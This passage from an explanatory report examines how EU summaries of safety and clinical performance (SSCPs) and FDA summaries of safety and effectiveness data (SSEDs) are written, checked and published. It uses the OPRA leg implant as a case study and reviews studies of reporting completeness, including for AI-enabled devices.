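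The notified body judges the device itself separately and records its reasons for granting or refusing a certificate in an unpublished assessment report. An outsider can infer from the certificate that the notified body found the evidence sufficient, but can't tell how close the decision was or what the reviewers questioned.

The template gives the notified body almost no space in the SSCP for its own views. Section 1 gives its name and number, section 5 should state whether the body accepted a claim of equivalence, and the revision history has a box to show whether it validated that version. A tick in that box means only that the text passed the three tests above, but a patient who sees it might think that an independent expert had endorsed the company's conclusions about benefits and risks.

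### Summaries that go online before validation

For class III devices and most class IIb implants, the notified body validates the SSCP before it issues the certificate. The rule is looser for class IIa implants, such as some placed in the teeth, and for certain simple class IIb implants listed in Article 52(4) of the MDR, such as sutures and staples. One certificate can cover many of these products. The notified body must validate at least one SSCP before issuing the certificate, and can validate the others during the certificate's term of up to five years.

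Under Rev.1, the notified body uploads every SSCP on the day it uploads the certificate, including those it has not validated. The public can therefore read an SSCP that nobody outside the company has checked. The manufacturer should mark it as unvalidated in the revision history, but that comes at the end of the part for professionals, so a reader who stops earlier won't see the warning.

BSI's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1359 and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1451* (2026), a notice from a large certification company, describes two changes to the MDR. The first expands the list of class IIb implants for which the notified body doesn't have to assess the technical documentation of every device. Under the guide, the same list determines which SSCPs can wait, so more SSCPs can presumably wait now. The second exempts more implants and class III devices from clinical investigations.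 These devices still need an SSCP, but some may have no trial of their own to report in it. Both changes took effect on 19 July 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *New European Commission Delegated Regulations on Medical Devices* (2026).

### The manufacturer as the notified body's customer

The manufacturer that writes an SSCP also chooses and pays the notified body that validates it. It can pick any body designated for its type of device and take its next product to a different one. A reviewer who repeatedly sends back a draft over its tone delays the client and may lose the notified body a contract, while letting the tone pass will probably bring the reviewer no complaints.

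New EU rules on assessment procedures may affect this competition. Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* explains that the Commission acted because notified bodies interpreted the procedures differently, which made the process unpredictable. More uniform procedures should make it harder for manufacturers to shop around for a lenient reviewer. Manufacturers will also see more about how each body performs before they choose one. If they mostly look at speed, careful reviewers could lose business.

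The EU's main safeguard is that public authorities supervise these private checkers, called notified bodies. Before a member state designates one, its own authority assesses the applicant together with a team that normally has three experts, one from the Commission and two from other member states. They study the applicant's documents and inspect its premises. A state that designates a body against the Medical Device Coordination Group's recommendation must justify its decision, and the Commission and other member states have 28 days to object.

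After designating a notified body, the authority re-assesses it and audits it on site at least once a year. The authority also watches the body's staff at work in manufacturers' factories and can arrive unannounced. It re-examines a sample of the body's reviews, with particular attention to high-risk devices and clinical evaluations, to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. It can suspend, restrict or withdraw a designation, and can make the body withdraw certificates it should not have issued. The MDR also prohibits notified bodies from linking the pay of managers and assessors to the results of assessments.

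This gives a notified body good reason not to certify a dangerous device, because losing its designation would cost it far more than losing one client. The deterrent is probably weaker for a poor SSCP. The MDR requires authorities to check a sample of the notified body's reviews of technical documentation and clinical evaluations, but this requirement doesn't mention the SSCP. An authority could still check the SSCP, since the draft is part of the application. Injuries may eventually expose a bad certificate, but a slanted SSCP can go unnoticed indefinitely because outsiders can't compare it with the file. The public also learns little about the supervision, because each member state's yearly report on it is confidential, apart from a published summary.

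### Expert panels

For some high-risk devices, independent experts also examine the clinical evidence. Article 54 of the MDR applies to class III implants and to class IIb devices that deliver medicines into the body or remove them. The notified body must send its assessment of the clinical evaluation to an expert panel unless an exception applies, for instance for some modifications of a device that the same manufacturer already sells. The panel can decline to give an opinion, for example if the device isn't novel. If the notified body goes against the panel's advice, it must fully justify this, and the Commission publishes both the opinion and the justification.

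A published panel opinion gives readers an assessment that neither the manufacturer nor its paid reviewer wrote. However, the panel advises on the evidence and doesn't edit the SSCP. The template also has no heading for the panel's opinion, so a doctor who reads only the SSCP may not learn of any doubts the experts had.

### Liability for a misleading summary

The MDR has no specific penalty for a misleading SSCP. It leaves penalties for breaches of its rules to the member states, which must make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive, so the penalty a company faces depends on the country. Hulstaert and colleagues point out that misleading information can be grounds for legal action, but not every misled reader can recover money. Under EU product liability law, a patient generally has to prove that a defective device caused harm. An SSCP that played down a known risk could help to prove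 the defect, but a patient who was misled and not injured would have a much weaker case.

The notified body has a more immediate sanction. For a class III device it must validate the SSCP before issuing the certificate, so it can hold up the sale of the device until the manufacturer corrects the text. This only works if the notified body notices the problem and is willing to delay a paying client. (The Commission's proposal to end separate validation would remove this step.)

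### Where to find SSCPs now

For the first five years of the MDR, using EUDAMED was voluntary, and many manufacturers instead put their SSCPs on their own websites. A surgeon who wanted to compare four hip implants might have to search four company sites. Each company could also replace an old version without leaving a public copy.

On 27 November 2025 the EU published a Commission decision that four of EUDAMED's six modules worked as specified, and this started a six-month countdown. MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* (2026) confirms that the four became mandatory on 28 May 2026. They cover:

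- the registration of companies
- the registration of devices
- notified bodies and certificates
- market surveillance, a module that only the authorities use, according to the Austrian regulator BASG's *Mandatory use of the first four modules of EUDAMED* (2025)

SSCPs go with the certificates, so a notified body that issues a certificate for a class III device today should upload the validated SSCP at the same time. For devices that were already on the market, manufacturers have until 28 November 2026 to register them, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's *Mandatory use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices*. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* explains that notified bodies have until 28 May 2027 to enter certificates they issued under the MDR before the module became mandatory.

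The May 2027 deadline appears to cover the summaries as well. DDReg Pharma's *EUDAMED Fully Functional EU Sets 2026 Deadline* (2025) lists "Master SSPs" among the documents due by then. This is weak evidence, because the source is a consultancy's blog post and "SSP" strictly refers to the summaries for diagnostic tests. But it would be odd to upload the certificates by that date without the SSCPs that belong with them.

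In October 2026, a reader should look in EUDAMED first and try the manufacturer's website if the SSCP isn't there. Some devices won't have one in either place, because those still on sale under certificates from the old directives generally don't need an SSCP. A reader who finds an SSCP may still be unable to follow its references. According to the guide, manufacturers should point to full clinical investigation reports in EUDAMED where they are available, but the module for clinical investigations is one of the two that are not yet mandatory.

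## What do the two summaries tell a reader about the same device?

The OPRA Implant System attaches an artificial leg directly to the thigh bone. The FDA has published an SSED for it, and the manufacturer, the Swedish company Integrum, has posted the device's SSCP on its own website. The two summaries share a product name but differ in date, author and identifying codes, which makes them harder to compare. A single implant can illustrate the formats but can't show how good SSEDs and SSCPs are in general, and a company that posts its SSCP publicly may not be typical.

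### The implant and its path to approval

Most people who lose a leg above the knee wear an artificial leg with a socket that fits over the stump. OPRA replaces the socket with an implant, which takes two operations to put in. In the first, the surgeon anchors a part called the fixture inside the thigh bone. In the second, the surgeon attaches an abutment to the fixture, and the artificial leg connects to the abutment outside the body. Infection is a concern because the abutment passes permanently through the skin.

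European patients had access to OPRA long before Americans did. It received its first CE mark in 1999, according to the patient part of the SSCP, Integrum's *Summary of Safety and Clinical performance (SSCP) OPRA Implant System* (2025). It went on sale in the United States in 2015 under a humanitarian device exemption, according to the trade magazine The O&P EDGE, and the FDA granted full premarket approval on 18 December 2020.

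The FDA has therefore summarised the evidence twice. Its *OPRA Device Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit*, written for the humanitarian route, is 32 pages long. Its later *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2020) is 46 pages long and had to support a finding of effectiveness, which the humanitarian route doesn't require. According to the earlier summary, the FDA approved OPRA only for use with specified prosthetic parts from one manufacturer, Otto Bock. A patient who already owns a knee joint from another company can check the current labelling to see whether that restriction still applies.

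### Matching the documents

| | SSED | SSCP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 18 December 2020 | 6 May 2025 (revision 03, part for professionals) |
| Author | The FDA | Integrum |
| Checker | The FDA | BSI's Dutch notified body |
| Device identifier | Application number P190009 | Basic UDI-DI 73401521oprasystemRW |
| Regulatory category | Premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices | Class IIb, the second-highest of four |
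| Advice from an outside panel | None | Not required for this type of device |

The two summaries share no identifier. A code called the Basic UDI-DI links an SSCP to a device in EUDAMED, while the FDA files its summary under an application number. A reader has to match the two by trade name, which can stay the same through several design changes. For the heart implant WATCHMAN FLX, the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2020) lists the original WATCHMAN and its successor under the same application number, so anyone who takes a figure from that document needs to check which of the two it describes. For OPRA, the safest way to confirm that both summaries cover the same version is to compare their component lists and the SSCP's account of earlier versions.

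The class labels don't match either, because the two systems sort devices by different rules. "Class IIb" doesn't by itself mean that OPRA is less dangerous than the American route implies. The class does affect how much outside scrutiny the public can see. The EU's expert panels don't review OPRA because it is a class IIb implant that has nothing to do with medicines. The FDA didn't obtain a panel recommendation before it approved OPRA in 2020. So a doctor has no published expert opinion from either system, on that approval or on the European certificate, to compare with the summaries.

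The patient part of the SSCP also contains a small, harmless mistake. Integrum gives the legal basis for the classification as "Annex VII – Rule 8" of the MDR, but the classification rules are in Annex VIII, while Annex VII sets requirements for notified bodies. If BSI validated this revision, it missed the mistake too. Anyone can catch this mistake because the MDR is public, but a reader could catch a mistyped infection rate only if the same figure appeared in another published source.

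### Patients and indications

In the SSED, the FDA limits OPRA to people who lost a leg above the knee because of trauma or cancer and who have, or are likely to have, problems with rehabilitation. This excludes people who lost a leg to diabetes or vascular disease. Innolitics' *OPRA Implant System*, a page that reproduces the SSED, also lists neuropathy, active infection, metabolic bone disease, pregnancy and being unable to attend follow-up among the reasons not to use the implant.

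A doctor should read these limits before looking at any success rate. Most of the excluded patients would probably heal less well or face a higher risk of infection, so the reported results may be better than the doctor's own patients could expect. The limits also matter when comparing the two summaries. If the European indication is broader than the American one, the SSCP could show more complications even if surgeons in both places do equally good work.

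### Was the study 51 patients or 65?

Sources differ on the size of the pivotal study. Integrum's US labelling, *OPRA™ Implant System*, describes "the original 51-patient" study at length, while The O&P EDGE reports that the FDA evaluated the device in a study of 65 people who received the implant. The word "original" suggests that more patients joined later, and the FDA may have counted them when it moved OPRA from the humanitarian exemption to full approval. But the 65 people could also be a different group that only partly overlaps with the first.

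The difference matters in a study this small. If surgeons had to remove the implant from five patients, that would be 9.8% of 51 but 7.7% of 65. A company or an agency could correctly report either figure, so a reader should check how many patients each percentage is based on before comparing them.

Both studies were also small enough to miss uncommon harms. A complication that affects one patient in 50 has a 36% chance of not appearing among 51 patients, and a 27% chance among 65. A harm that never occurred in the smaller group could plausibly have a true rate as high as 6%. With 51 patients, the 5% cut-off that the FDA allows would leave out any event that happened to only one or two people, so readers are better served if the reviewer lists every serious event.

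Effectiveness is harder to judge than the number of infections or removals. The study measured it with the Questionnaire for Persons with a Transfemoral Amputation, on which patients rate their own situation. This is a sensible way to find out whether a leg is useful in daily life. But patients know they have had the surgery, and many will have enrolled when their old prosthesis was giving them the most trouble, so some would have reported improvement even if the implant had not helped. If all 65 participants received the implant, as the magazine's wording implies, the study had no untreated group from which to estimate how much of the improvement would have been reported anyway.

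### Date, author and template

The SSCP is more than four years newer than the SSED, so European readers have a better chance of finding late complications, but the two sets of rates are harder to compare. The share of patients who have ever had an infection can only rise as they live longer with the implant, so a higher figure in the SSCP might reflect longer follow-up. The rates are comparable only at the same number of years after surgery.

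It is also hard to tell whether a difference in emphasis comes from the author or the template. The US labelling helps because Integrum wrote it for the same approval that the FDA describes in the SSED. If Integrum describes the same study more positively there than the FDA does, the most likely reason is the difference in author. If Integrum reports a complication in its US labelling but not in its SSCP, the author is the same, so the template, the regulator or the date is a better explanation.

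The labelling is detailed. Its clinical part takes up about 20 pages, including about three each on the study's design, adverse events and effectiveness results, and about seven on "additional analysis". An outside statistician would want to know which of those additional analyses the investigators planned before they saw the data, because a long search through a small dataset will usually turn up something favourable. The study protocol should show which ones were planned, if the FDA releases it on request.

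European readers can also follow changes over time. The company's website has an earlier revision of the patient part, Integrum's *Summary of Safety and Performance SSCP Patients* (2024), so a patient can compare revisions 02 and 03 for new risks or softer wording.

### What a patient can find

The SSCP serves patients better than the SSED does, at least in format. Integrum wrote a separate part for lay readers. The company's SSCP page introduces it in English, German, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian, and refers anyone who wants more to the longer version for professionals, Integrum's *Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP)* (2025). The FDA offers a short web page, *Osseonachored Prostheses for Rehabiliation of Amputees (OPRA)TM Implant System* (the spelling is the agency's), with questions such as "What is it?" and links to the SSED and labelling. An American patient who wants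 the full evidence has to go from that page to the SSED, a 46-page technical document.

Access isn't always this easy in Europe. Biosensors' *ALLEGRA™ Summary of Safety and Clinical Performance (SSCP) for patients* offers the patient summary for ALLEGRA, an artificial heart valve, only to people who fill in a request form with the serial number from their implant card. Someone still deciding whether to have the operation has no serial number, so they can't use the form. EUDAMED should eventually remove this obstacle.

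### What outsiders can't check

A doctor can use the OPRA documents to decide whether a patient resembles the people in the study, and a patient can learn which harms to ask about. The documents are less useful to a statistician. Without each patient's record, nobody outside Integrum and its reviewers can recalculate the questionnaire scores, see whether the people who dropped out were doing worse, or check whether a doctor recorded a serious infection as a minor one. Outsiders also can't work out separate results for cancer patients if the published tables combine their results with those of trauma patients.

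Agreement between the two summaries would only partly reassure such a reader, because both rely on data that Integrum supplied. An error in the original records could appear in both, though the FDA's inspections before approval provide some protection against such errors.

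## How complete and accurate are the summaries?

We can't judge the summaries in general from one implant, but researchers have examined dozens of SSEDs at a time, mostly for heart devices. Their results bear on both how strong the evidence for a device was and how faithfully the summary reported it, which are separate questions. If the FDA approves a heart valve on the basis of one small trial with no comparison group, and states this plainly in the SSED, the summary is good even though the evidence is weak. A large randomised trial may provide strong evidence, but its summary is still bad if it omits a quarter of the strokes.

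Researchers can judge the strength of the evidence from the summaries alone, but to judge accuracy they need something to compare the summaries with. Ideally they would use the manufacturer's confidential file. Since they can't get it, they have used journal articles about the same trials, which usually describe research that the manufacturer paid for.

### The evidence for heart devices

Dhruva, Bero and Redberg (2009), in *Strength of study evidence examined by the FDA in premarket approval*, reviewed the SSEDs for 78 premarket approvals of high-risk cardiovascular devices between 2000 and 2007. These described 123 studies, most of which fell well short of what a drug company would need:

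- Only 33 studies (27%) assigned patients to treatments at random, and 17 (14%) used blinding, which means that patients, doctors or assessors did not know who had received which treatment.
- A single study supported 51 of the 78 approvals (65%).
- The studies had 213 primary endpoints. For only 111 of them (52%) was there any comparison with a control group, and 34 of those comparisons used retrospective controls, such as the records of earlier patients.
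- 187 of the primary endpoints (88%) were surrogates, which stand in for the outcome that patients care about.

*FDA and Medical Devices* (DiMarco, 2010) explains that a surrogate for a pacemaker lead might be whether the doctor managed to implant it. That is useful, but patients would rather know whether the lead prevents deaths or fainting. Follow-up ranged from a year for devices inside the heart to one day for products that close a puncture in the femoral artery. One day may be long enough to see whether a puncture has closed, so a short study was not necessarily a bad one.

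The FDA thinks drug trials are often the wrong standard for devices. *FDA Offers its Views on Medical Device Trials* (Brennan, 2017) summarises an article by Owen Faris and Jeffrey Shuren, two officials at the agency's device centre. They argue that implanting a placebo device would be unethical and impractical, so blinding may be impossible. Manufacturers also improve their devices continually, which they could not do if every new version needed a full trial. In its guidance on pivotal studies, the FDA prefers randomised, double-blind, controlled trials but accepts that some devices can't be tested this way, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Articulates Design Principles For Pivotal Trials In Final Guidance*.

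This is a good defence of an unblinded pacemaker trial, but it doesn't explain why nearly half the primary endpoints had no comparison group. It also doesn't rule out all blinding. *Recommended methodologies for clinical investigations of high-risk medical devices* (Fraser, Buccheri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who assess the outcomes can always be independent and blinded. For example, a specialist can decide whether a patient had a stroke without knowing which device the patient received.

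The evidence doesn't seem to have become much stronger since. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* (Swanson, Johnston and Ross, 2021) examined 165 pivotal trials behind new high-risk cardiovascular devices that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2020. Of these, 36% were randomised and 13% were blinded. Even among the trials that finished after December 2007, the figures were only 37% and 14%. Dhruva's team counted every study in the SSEDs, while Swanson's counted only the pivotal ones. Pivotal trials should be better than the rest, so the comparison probably favours the later period.

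More recent data show that even a perfect summary of the evidence at approval can miss problems that emerge later. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on a study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues at Yale of 193 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. The pivotal studies typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Devices whose pivotal study had a single group and no controls were more likely to have a recall of the most serious kind than devices tested against a concurrent control group (33% against 6%). However, only 20 devices had such a recall, so this difference is based on few cases.

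### Omissions from the SSEDs

Dhruva and her colleagues had to rely on the SSEDs for their information about the trials, so they couldn't tell that a trial was blinded if the FDA's reviewer didn't mention it. Science 2.0's *FDA approving medical devices without sound evidence* reports that they acknowledged this limitation but argued that an SSED should be a thorough and accurate account of the FDA's critique. That is a fair complaint about the documents, but it also means that some of the apparent weakness in the evidence could be due to incomplete reporting.

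Some gaps were clearly in the reporting, the study design or both. DiMarco notes that 17 of the 123 studies had no stated primary endpoint, and many others had several endpoints without identifying the main one. Readers of those SSEDs couldn't tell whether the device had passed a test set in advance or had only done well on some measure.

Other findings show that the summaries disclose weaknesses in the studies. Dhruva and colleagues found that the number of patients enrolled differed from the number analysed in 122 of 157 cases (78%), which they could tell only because the FDA had published both numbers. The FDA's summaries also made it possible to check what happened to "training" patients, on whom a doctor learns to use a new device. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a 2012 review, reports that 20 of the 123 studies enrolled such patients and all 20 excluded them from the analysis.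 A careful reader of the SSED could therefore work out that a hospital using one of these devices for the first time should expect somewhat worse results than the headline figures.

Goodier's *Study finds selective reporting of trials of high-risk heart devices* reports that Rita Redberg, who worked on the 2009 study, has also criticised the omission of the investigators' names, the trial locations and the trial's own name. Without these details, it is hard to find other accounts of the same trial. Swanson's team struggled to find them, and a busy surgeon would probably do worse. When a second researcher on the team rechecked 132 items that the first had marked as missing or inconsistent, the two disagreed on 35, and 18 of those disagreements were about whether a journal article existed.

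The FDA's reporting has improved in at least one way. More recent approvals link to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials, although Swanson and colleagues found that the links were not always accurate. They also found a primary effectiveness outcome and its main result in the FDA documents for all 165 pivotal trials. Part of the apparent improvement over 17 missing endpoints out of 123 comes from how they chose the sample. They excluded studies with missing data, so the trials with the worst documentation may not have been counted.

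Researchers could measure completeness directly by scoring a random sample of recent SSEDs against the FDA's own template. For example, they could count how many give the rate of each serious adverse event and how many account for every patient who dropped out, neither of which the studies of heart devices measured.

### SSEDs against journal articles

Companies and their investigators usually also publish trials in medical journals, which doctors are more likely to read. Chang, Dhruva and colleagues (2015), in *Selective reporting in trials of high risk cardiovascular devices*, compared the FDA documents with the journal articles. They searched for an article on each of the 177 studies described in the FDA documents for 106 cardiovascular devices approved between 2000 and 2010.

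They found articles for only 86 of the studies (49%). For the other 91, the FDA's summary may have been the only detailed public account. *Trust and transparency in clinical trials of medical devices* (Kramer and Cutlip, 2015) reports that 112 of the 177 studies were pivotal, and TCTMD's *Data Submitted to FDA in Support of Cardiovascular Devices Often Differ* reports that 66 pivotal studies were published. These figures imply that about four in ten pivotal studies had not appeared in a journal by January 2013.

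When a study had both an SSED and a journal article, the two often didn't match. The number of enrolled patients differed in 22 of the 86 studies (26%), by about 13 patients on average and by as many as 181. Of the 152 primary endpoints in the SSEDs, the journal articles described three as secondary, left 43 unlabelled and omitted 15. The results were identical for 69 endpoints, similar for 35 and substantially different for 17. The researchers couldn't compare the remaining 31.

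A mismatch between an FDA summary and a journal article doesn't show which one is wrong. A third of the published pivotal studies appeared in a journal before the FDA approved the device, so the FDA may have had later data. Articles published after approval may include longer follow-up. The FDA summary also isn't always the more cautious account. TCTMD reports that Medtronic's Talent thoracic stent looked better in the FDA summary than in the journal.

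Swanson and colleagues later did a similar comparison, partly to see whether a 2007 law had helped. The law, the FDA Amendments Act, requires companies to register trials and post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Journals published 58% of the trials that finished before it took effect and 85% of those that finished afterwards. Registration also rose, from 50% to 98%, as one would expect if the law caused the increase in publication, though the study can't prove that it did.

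The two comparisons give very different impressions of how well journals and SSEDs agree:

| | Chang and colleagues | Swanson and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of FDA approval | 2000–2010 | 2005–2020 |
| Studies sought in journals | All 177 in the FDA documents | 165 pivotal trials |
| Found in journals | 86 (49%) | 128 (78%) |
| What they compared | Every primary endpoint | One primary effectiveness endpoint per trial |
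| Agreement on results | 104 of 152 endpoints identical or similar (68%) | 120 of 128 trials (94%) |

Reporting probably did improve, but the later study's test was also easier to pass. If a trial had two primary endpoints and the journal article dropped one, Swanson's team could still count it as a match. They also didn't look at safety endpoints, and a company has at least as much reason to play down harms as to exaggerate benefits. The earlier study found a low publication rate partly because it included small preliminary studies, which Swanson's team left out. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, a 2025 review, reports that 20% to 51% of premarket studies of high-risk cardiovascular devices remain unpublished.

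Swanson's team also compared the conclusions, classing the FDA reviewer's view of each trial and the journal article's view as positive, equivocal or negative. The two agreed for 120 of 128 published trials, again 94%. In the other eight, the journal article's view was more favourable than the FDA reviewer's.

The 94% figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the FDA had rated 116 of the 128 published trials as positive, and on a three-step scale an article can't be rosier than that. So all eight of the rosier articles must come from the 12 trials that the FDA had rated negative or equivocal. When the FDA thought that a trial had gone badly or was unclear, the journal article gave a more favourable conclusion about two-thirds of the time. Twelve trials is a small number, and the researchers had no standard method for classing an article's conclusion. But an independent account matters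 most for these trials, and for most of them the SSED gave readers a less favourable conclusion than the journal article did.

This is the best evidence for having the regulator write, or at least control, the public summary. The FDA described disappointing trials as disappointing even though it had approved the devices. The SSEDs also let outsiders discover selective reporting in journals. This doesn't show that the SSEDs are accurate, because they and the journal articles both rely on the manufacturer's data. Swanson's team said a manufacturer might have named one primary endpoint in the protocol or register and then switched to another in its FDA documents, and called for more research on such switches.

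The benefit also depends on people reading the summaries. Redberg and her co-authors warned that doctors may not know that SSEDs exist.

### 510(k) summaries

The record is worse for devices that enter the market through 510(k) clearance. Medical Xpress' *Study finds information lacking from FDA on implanted medical devices* (2014) reports that the FDA was clearing about 400 moderate- to high-risk implants a year this way without clinical testing. Researchers found public evidence of equivalence for only 16% of the 50 new implants they checked, and for 3% of the 1,105 predicates (earlier devices used for comparison) that the companies had listed.

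AdvaMed (2016), the trade association for American device makers, takes a more favourable view of SSEDs and 510(k) summaries. It argues that they already provide significant transparency about clinical trials, and that independent regulators with the right expertise can see all the data. It warns that further disclosure could harm companies' research strategies and patients' access to new technology.

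The argument is much stronger for SSEDs than for 510(k) summaries. An SSED describes a trial in enough detail for a critic to find its weaknesses, as Dhruva's team did. For most of the 50 implants, critics had no published evidence to examine. In the companies' defence, a summary that reports no trial may accurately describe what the FDA received, and a company that filed a 510(k) statement had no summary to publish. The 16% figure therefore measures what the public can see, and may be a poor measure of companies' compliance with the rules or of the evidence the FDA saw.

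### Public evidence in Europe

Before the MDR, researchers could not have done studies like these in Europe, because manufacturers had no duty to publish a summary. The EU-funded CORE-MD project (Coordinating Research and Evidence for Medical Devices) searched the scientific literature instead. It found 641 studies of 114 high-risk devices, which Fraser and colleagues summarise:

| Type of device | Devices | Studies that were randomised trials | Published by the time of approval |
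| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiovascular | 71 | 19% | 9% |
| Orthopaedic | 30 | 9% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 13 | 29% | 18% |

(The last column appears to refer to all the studies, though the wording could also mean only the randomised trials.)

*Quality and transparency of evidence for implantable cardiovascular medical devices* (Siontis et al., 2023) found that 224 of 251 non-randomised trials of the heart devices (89%) were published after the device had received its CE mark. The few published earlier were smaller, with a median of 31 patients compared with 135. For orthopaedic implants, the median time from the first patient's entry into a study to the first publication was ten years, so a surgeon who adopted a new hip early would usually have had only the information the company chose to provide.

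These figures cover only published evidence. Manufacturers may have submitted good trials to notified bodies without publishing them, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happened. One reason for pessimism is that Hulstaert and colleagues reviewed 18 Belgian reimbursement applications and found that only half included evidence on quality of life or everyday functioning, although 11 of the devices were supposed to improve patients' quality of life directly.

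The CORE-MD reviews mostly cover the period before SSCPs existed, so they are more useful as a baseline than as an evaluation of the new system. An SSCP could fill much of the gap they found, because it should cover even trials that were never published in a journal. If companies comply, surgeons will be able to read about those 31-patient studies on the day the device goes on sale instead of years later.

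But the SSCP won't make the studies any larger. Hulstaert and colleagues cite an early report that found no improvement in the clinical evidence for implants under the MDR. There isn't much agreement on how much evidence a manufacturer needs. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes a consultant who was asked when clinical evidence is sufficient and replied "no one knows". Fraser and colleagues believe that a company may still be able to sell a high-risk device in Europe without any clinical investigation beforehand.

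### What is known about SSCPs

Studies that grade SSCPs as Dhruva's and Chang's teams graded SSEDs are hard to find. The best available evidence comes from people who help to write them. Al-Faruque (2022), in *Euro Convergence*, reports a talk by Rachel Gibbs, a consultant who had also worked as an auditor for the notified body BSI. She listed mistakes that she and her contacts at notified bodies kept seeing. Some were clerical, such as missing photographs and model numbers. Others would mislead a reader:

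- Manufacturers left out unfavourable clinical results that readers needed to understand how the device performed.
- They included marketing material.
- They didn't give the frequency of risks, or didn't explain when in the life of the device a side effect was likely to occur.
- They listed published studies without discussing what the studies meant.
- They failed to compare the benefits and risks of their device with those of the alternatives.
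- The SSCP, the instructions for use and the clinical evaluation report didn't match.

Gibbs gave no counts, so these mistakes could affect most SSCPs or only a few. She also worked for a firm that advises manufacturers and gains if they think SSCPs are hard to write. But her list matches what one would expect when a company summarises its own evidence, and she had seen the process from both sides.

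It is also partly good news for the notified bodies. Gibbs said that missing results are obvious to an auditor who has already read the clinical evaluation report. If auditors send such drafts back, the final SSCP may be much better than the first version. The public can't check this, because only the final version appears in EUDAMED. The mistakes on her list are all less subtle than an overall conclusion that overstates a weak result.

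Some manufacturers evidently expect the SSCP to reveal a lot. BSI notes that they are worried because the document is public and must give details about clinical evidence and adverse events.

Several basic facts about SSCPs remain unmeasured:

- the share of eligible devices for which a member of the public can actually find one
- the share that contain all eight items that Article 32 requires
- how often they give a rate and a time period for each serious harm
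- how often they omit or play down an unfavourable trial
- how closely the translations match the version that the notified body validated

A researcher could measure most of these without confidential data, but it may be too early to judge the system as a whole because notified bodies still have time to enter older certificates in EUDAMED. Once the SSCPs are there, the most revealing test would use devices sold in both the US and the EU. A researcher could check whether the manufacturer reports every trial described in the FDA's SSED in its SSCP, with the same primary endpoint and harms. This would show whether companies omit bad results, at least for devices that also went through premarket approval.

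### AI-enabled medical devices

Some medical devices are AI systems, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Most of these reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, so the public usually gets the company's 510(k) summary rather than an SSED. The results below therefore shouldn't count against the FDA's own summaries of high-risk devices.

A useful summary of such software would describe the cases from which the software learned (the training data), the separate cases on which the company measured its performance (the test data), and the results. The results should include sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software correctly flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). If some of the test cases were also in the training data, these figures will look better than they should, because the software has already learned from those cases.

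*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* introduces a codebook that works well as a checklist. It covers study design, efficacy, data availability, safety and possible bias. It also separates statistical measures, such as sensitivity, from clinical ones, such as survival or the time until treatment. A summary with only statistical measures would not show whether a program that finds more strokes on scans also gets patients treated sooner. Treatment might be no faster if, for example, the hospital has no specialist on duty at night.

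RAPS (2025), the news service of a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports on a study by Siontis and colleagues of what the FDA's public documents disclose. Judging by the reported percentages, the sample was about 900 devices, three-quarters of them in radiology. The companies had done a clinical performance study for 55.9% of the devices and stated that they had not done one for almost a quarter. For almost 20%, the documents didn't make clear whether one existed.

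The last two groups show the difference between weak evidence and poor reporting. If a company states that it did no clinical study, a hospital knows the evidence is weak and can test the software on its own patients first. If the summary omits this information, the hospital can't tell whether the evidence is weak. By this measure, roughly one summary in five was inadequate, regardless of the software's quality.

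Even where clinical studies existed, only 28.7% of them had information on results by sex, and 23.2% on results by age. An overall figure can hide differences between groups. Suppose a company tests its software on 150 men and 50 women who have a disease, and the software detects it in 140 of the men and 40 of the women. The overall sensitivity is 90%, but it is 93% for men and only 80% for women. A clinic that treats mostly women would want the figure for women, but most public summaries would not include it.

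The most common study design was retrospective (38.2%), which in radiology usually means running the software on stored scans. This is a less serious weakness than it would be for an implant, which can't be tested on old scans. Stored scans with a known diagnosis are a reasonable way to measure whether software reads scans correctly, but a poor way to find out how the software changes doctors' behavior, for instance whether they stop looking carefully at scans it has cleared.

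Companies can also reply, correctly, that a 510(k) summary only has to justify the claim of equivalence, but that doesn't help a hospital choose between two products. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies use the public summary to describe the model, the data used to develop and test it, and its performance. It suggested a "model card", a short description in a standard format, as one way to present this. The study that RAPS described came out within months of the draft, so it mostly reflects older practice. Companies are also not legally required to follow the draft.

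European buyers of medical AI will often find no SSCP. Article 32 requires one only for implants and class III devices, so software needs one only if it is in class III. For software in a lower class, a hospital has to rely on journal articles, the instructions for use and whatever else the manufacturer agrees to share.

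## What happens to the summary when the device changes or causes harm?

An SSED describes the evidence the FDA had when it made a particular decision. Section 814.9 in the eCFR requires the FDA to summarise the information on which it based its order. The FDA has no duty to add what doctors learn afterwards, so the SSED for the OPRA leg implant still describes the evidence as it stood in December 2020.

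The FDA can replace a posted document. Under the FDA's *SOPP 8795* (2026), staff at its biologics centre, which also reviews some devices, must submit the new version with a reason of at most 255 characters. The reason then appears under the link. This procedure lets staff correct a document but doesn't require anyone to add injuries that happened after approval.

### Types of PMA supplement

A company usually needs an approved PMA supplement before it makes a change that affects a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments* describes the types of supplement. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, counted how often companies used each type. They looked at 373 devices first approved between 2008 and 2019 and found 10,776 supplements by the end of 2021.

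| Type | Typical change | Number (share) | New SSED? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel-track | Significant change in design or performance, or a new use, that needs substantial clinical data | 132 (1.2%) | Yes |
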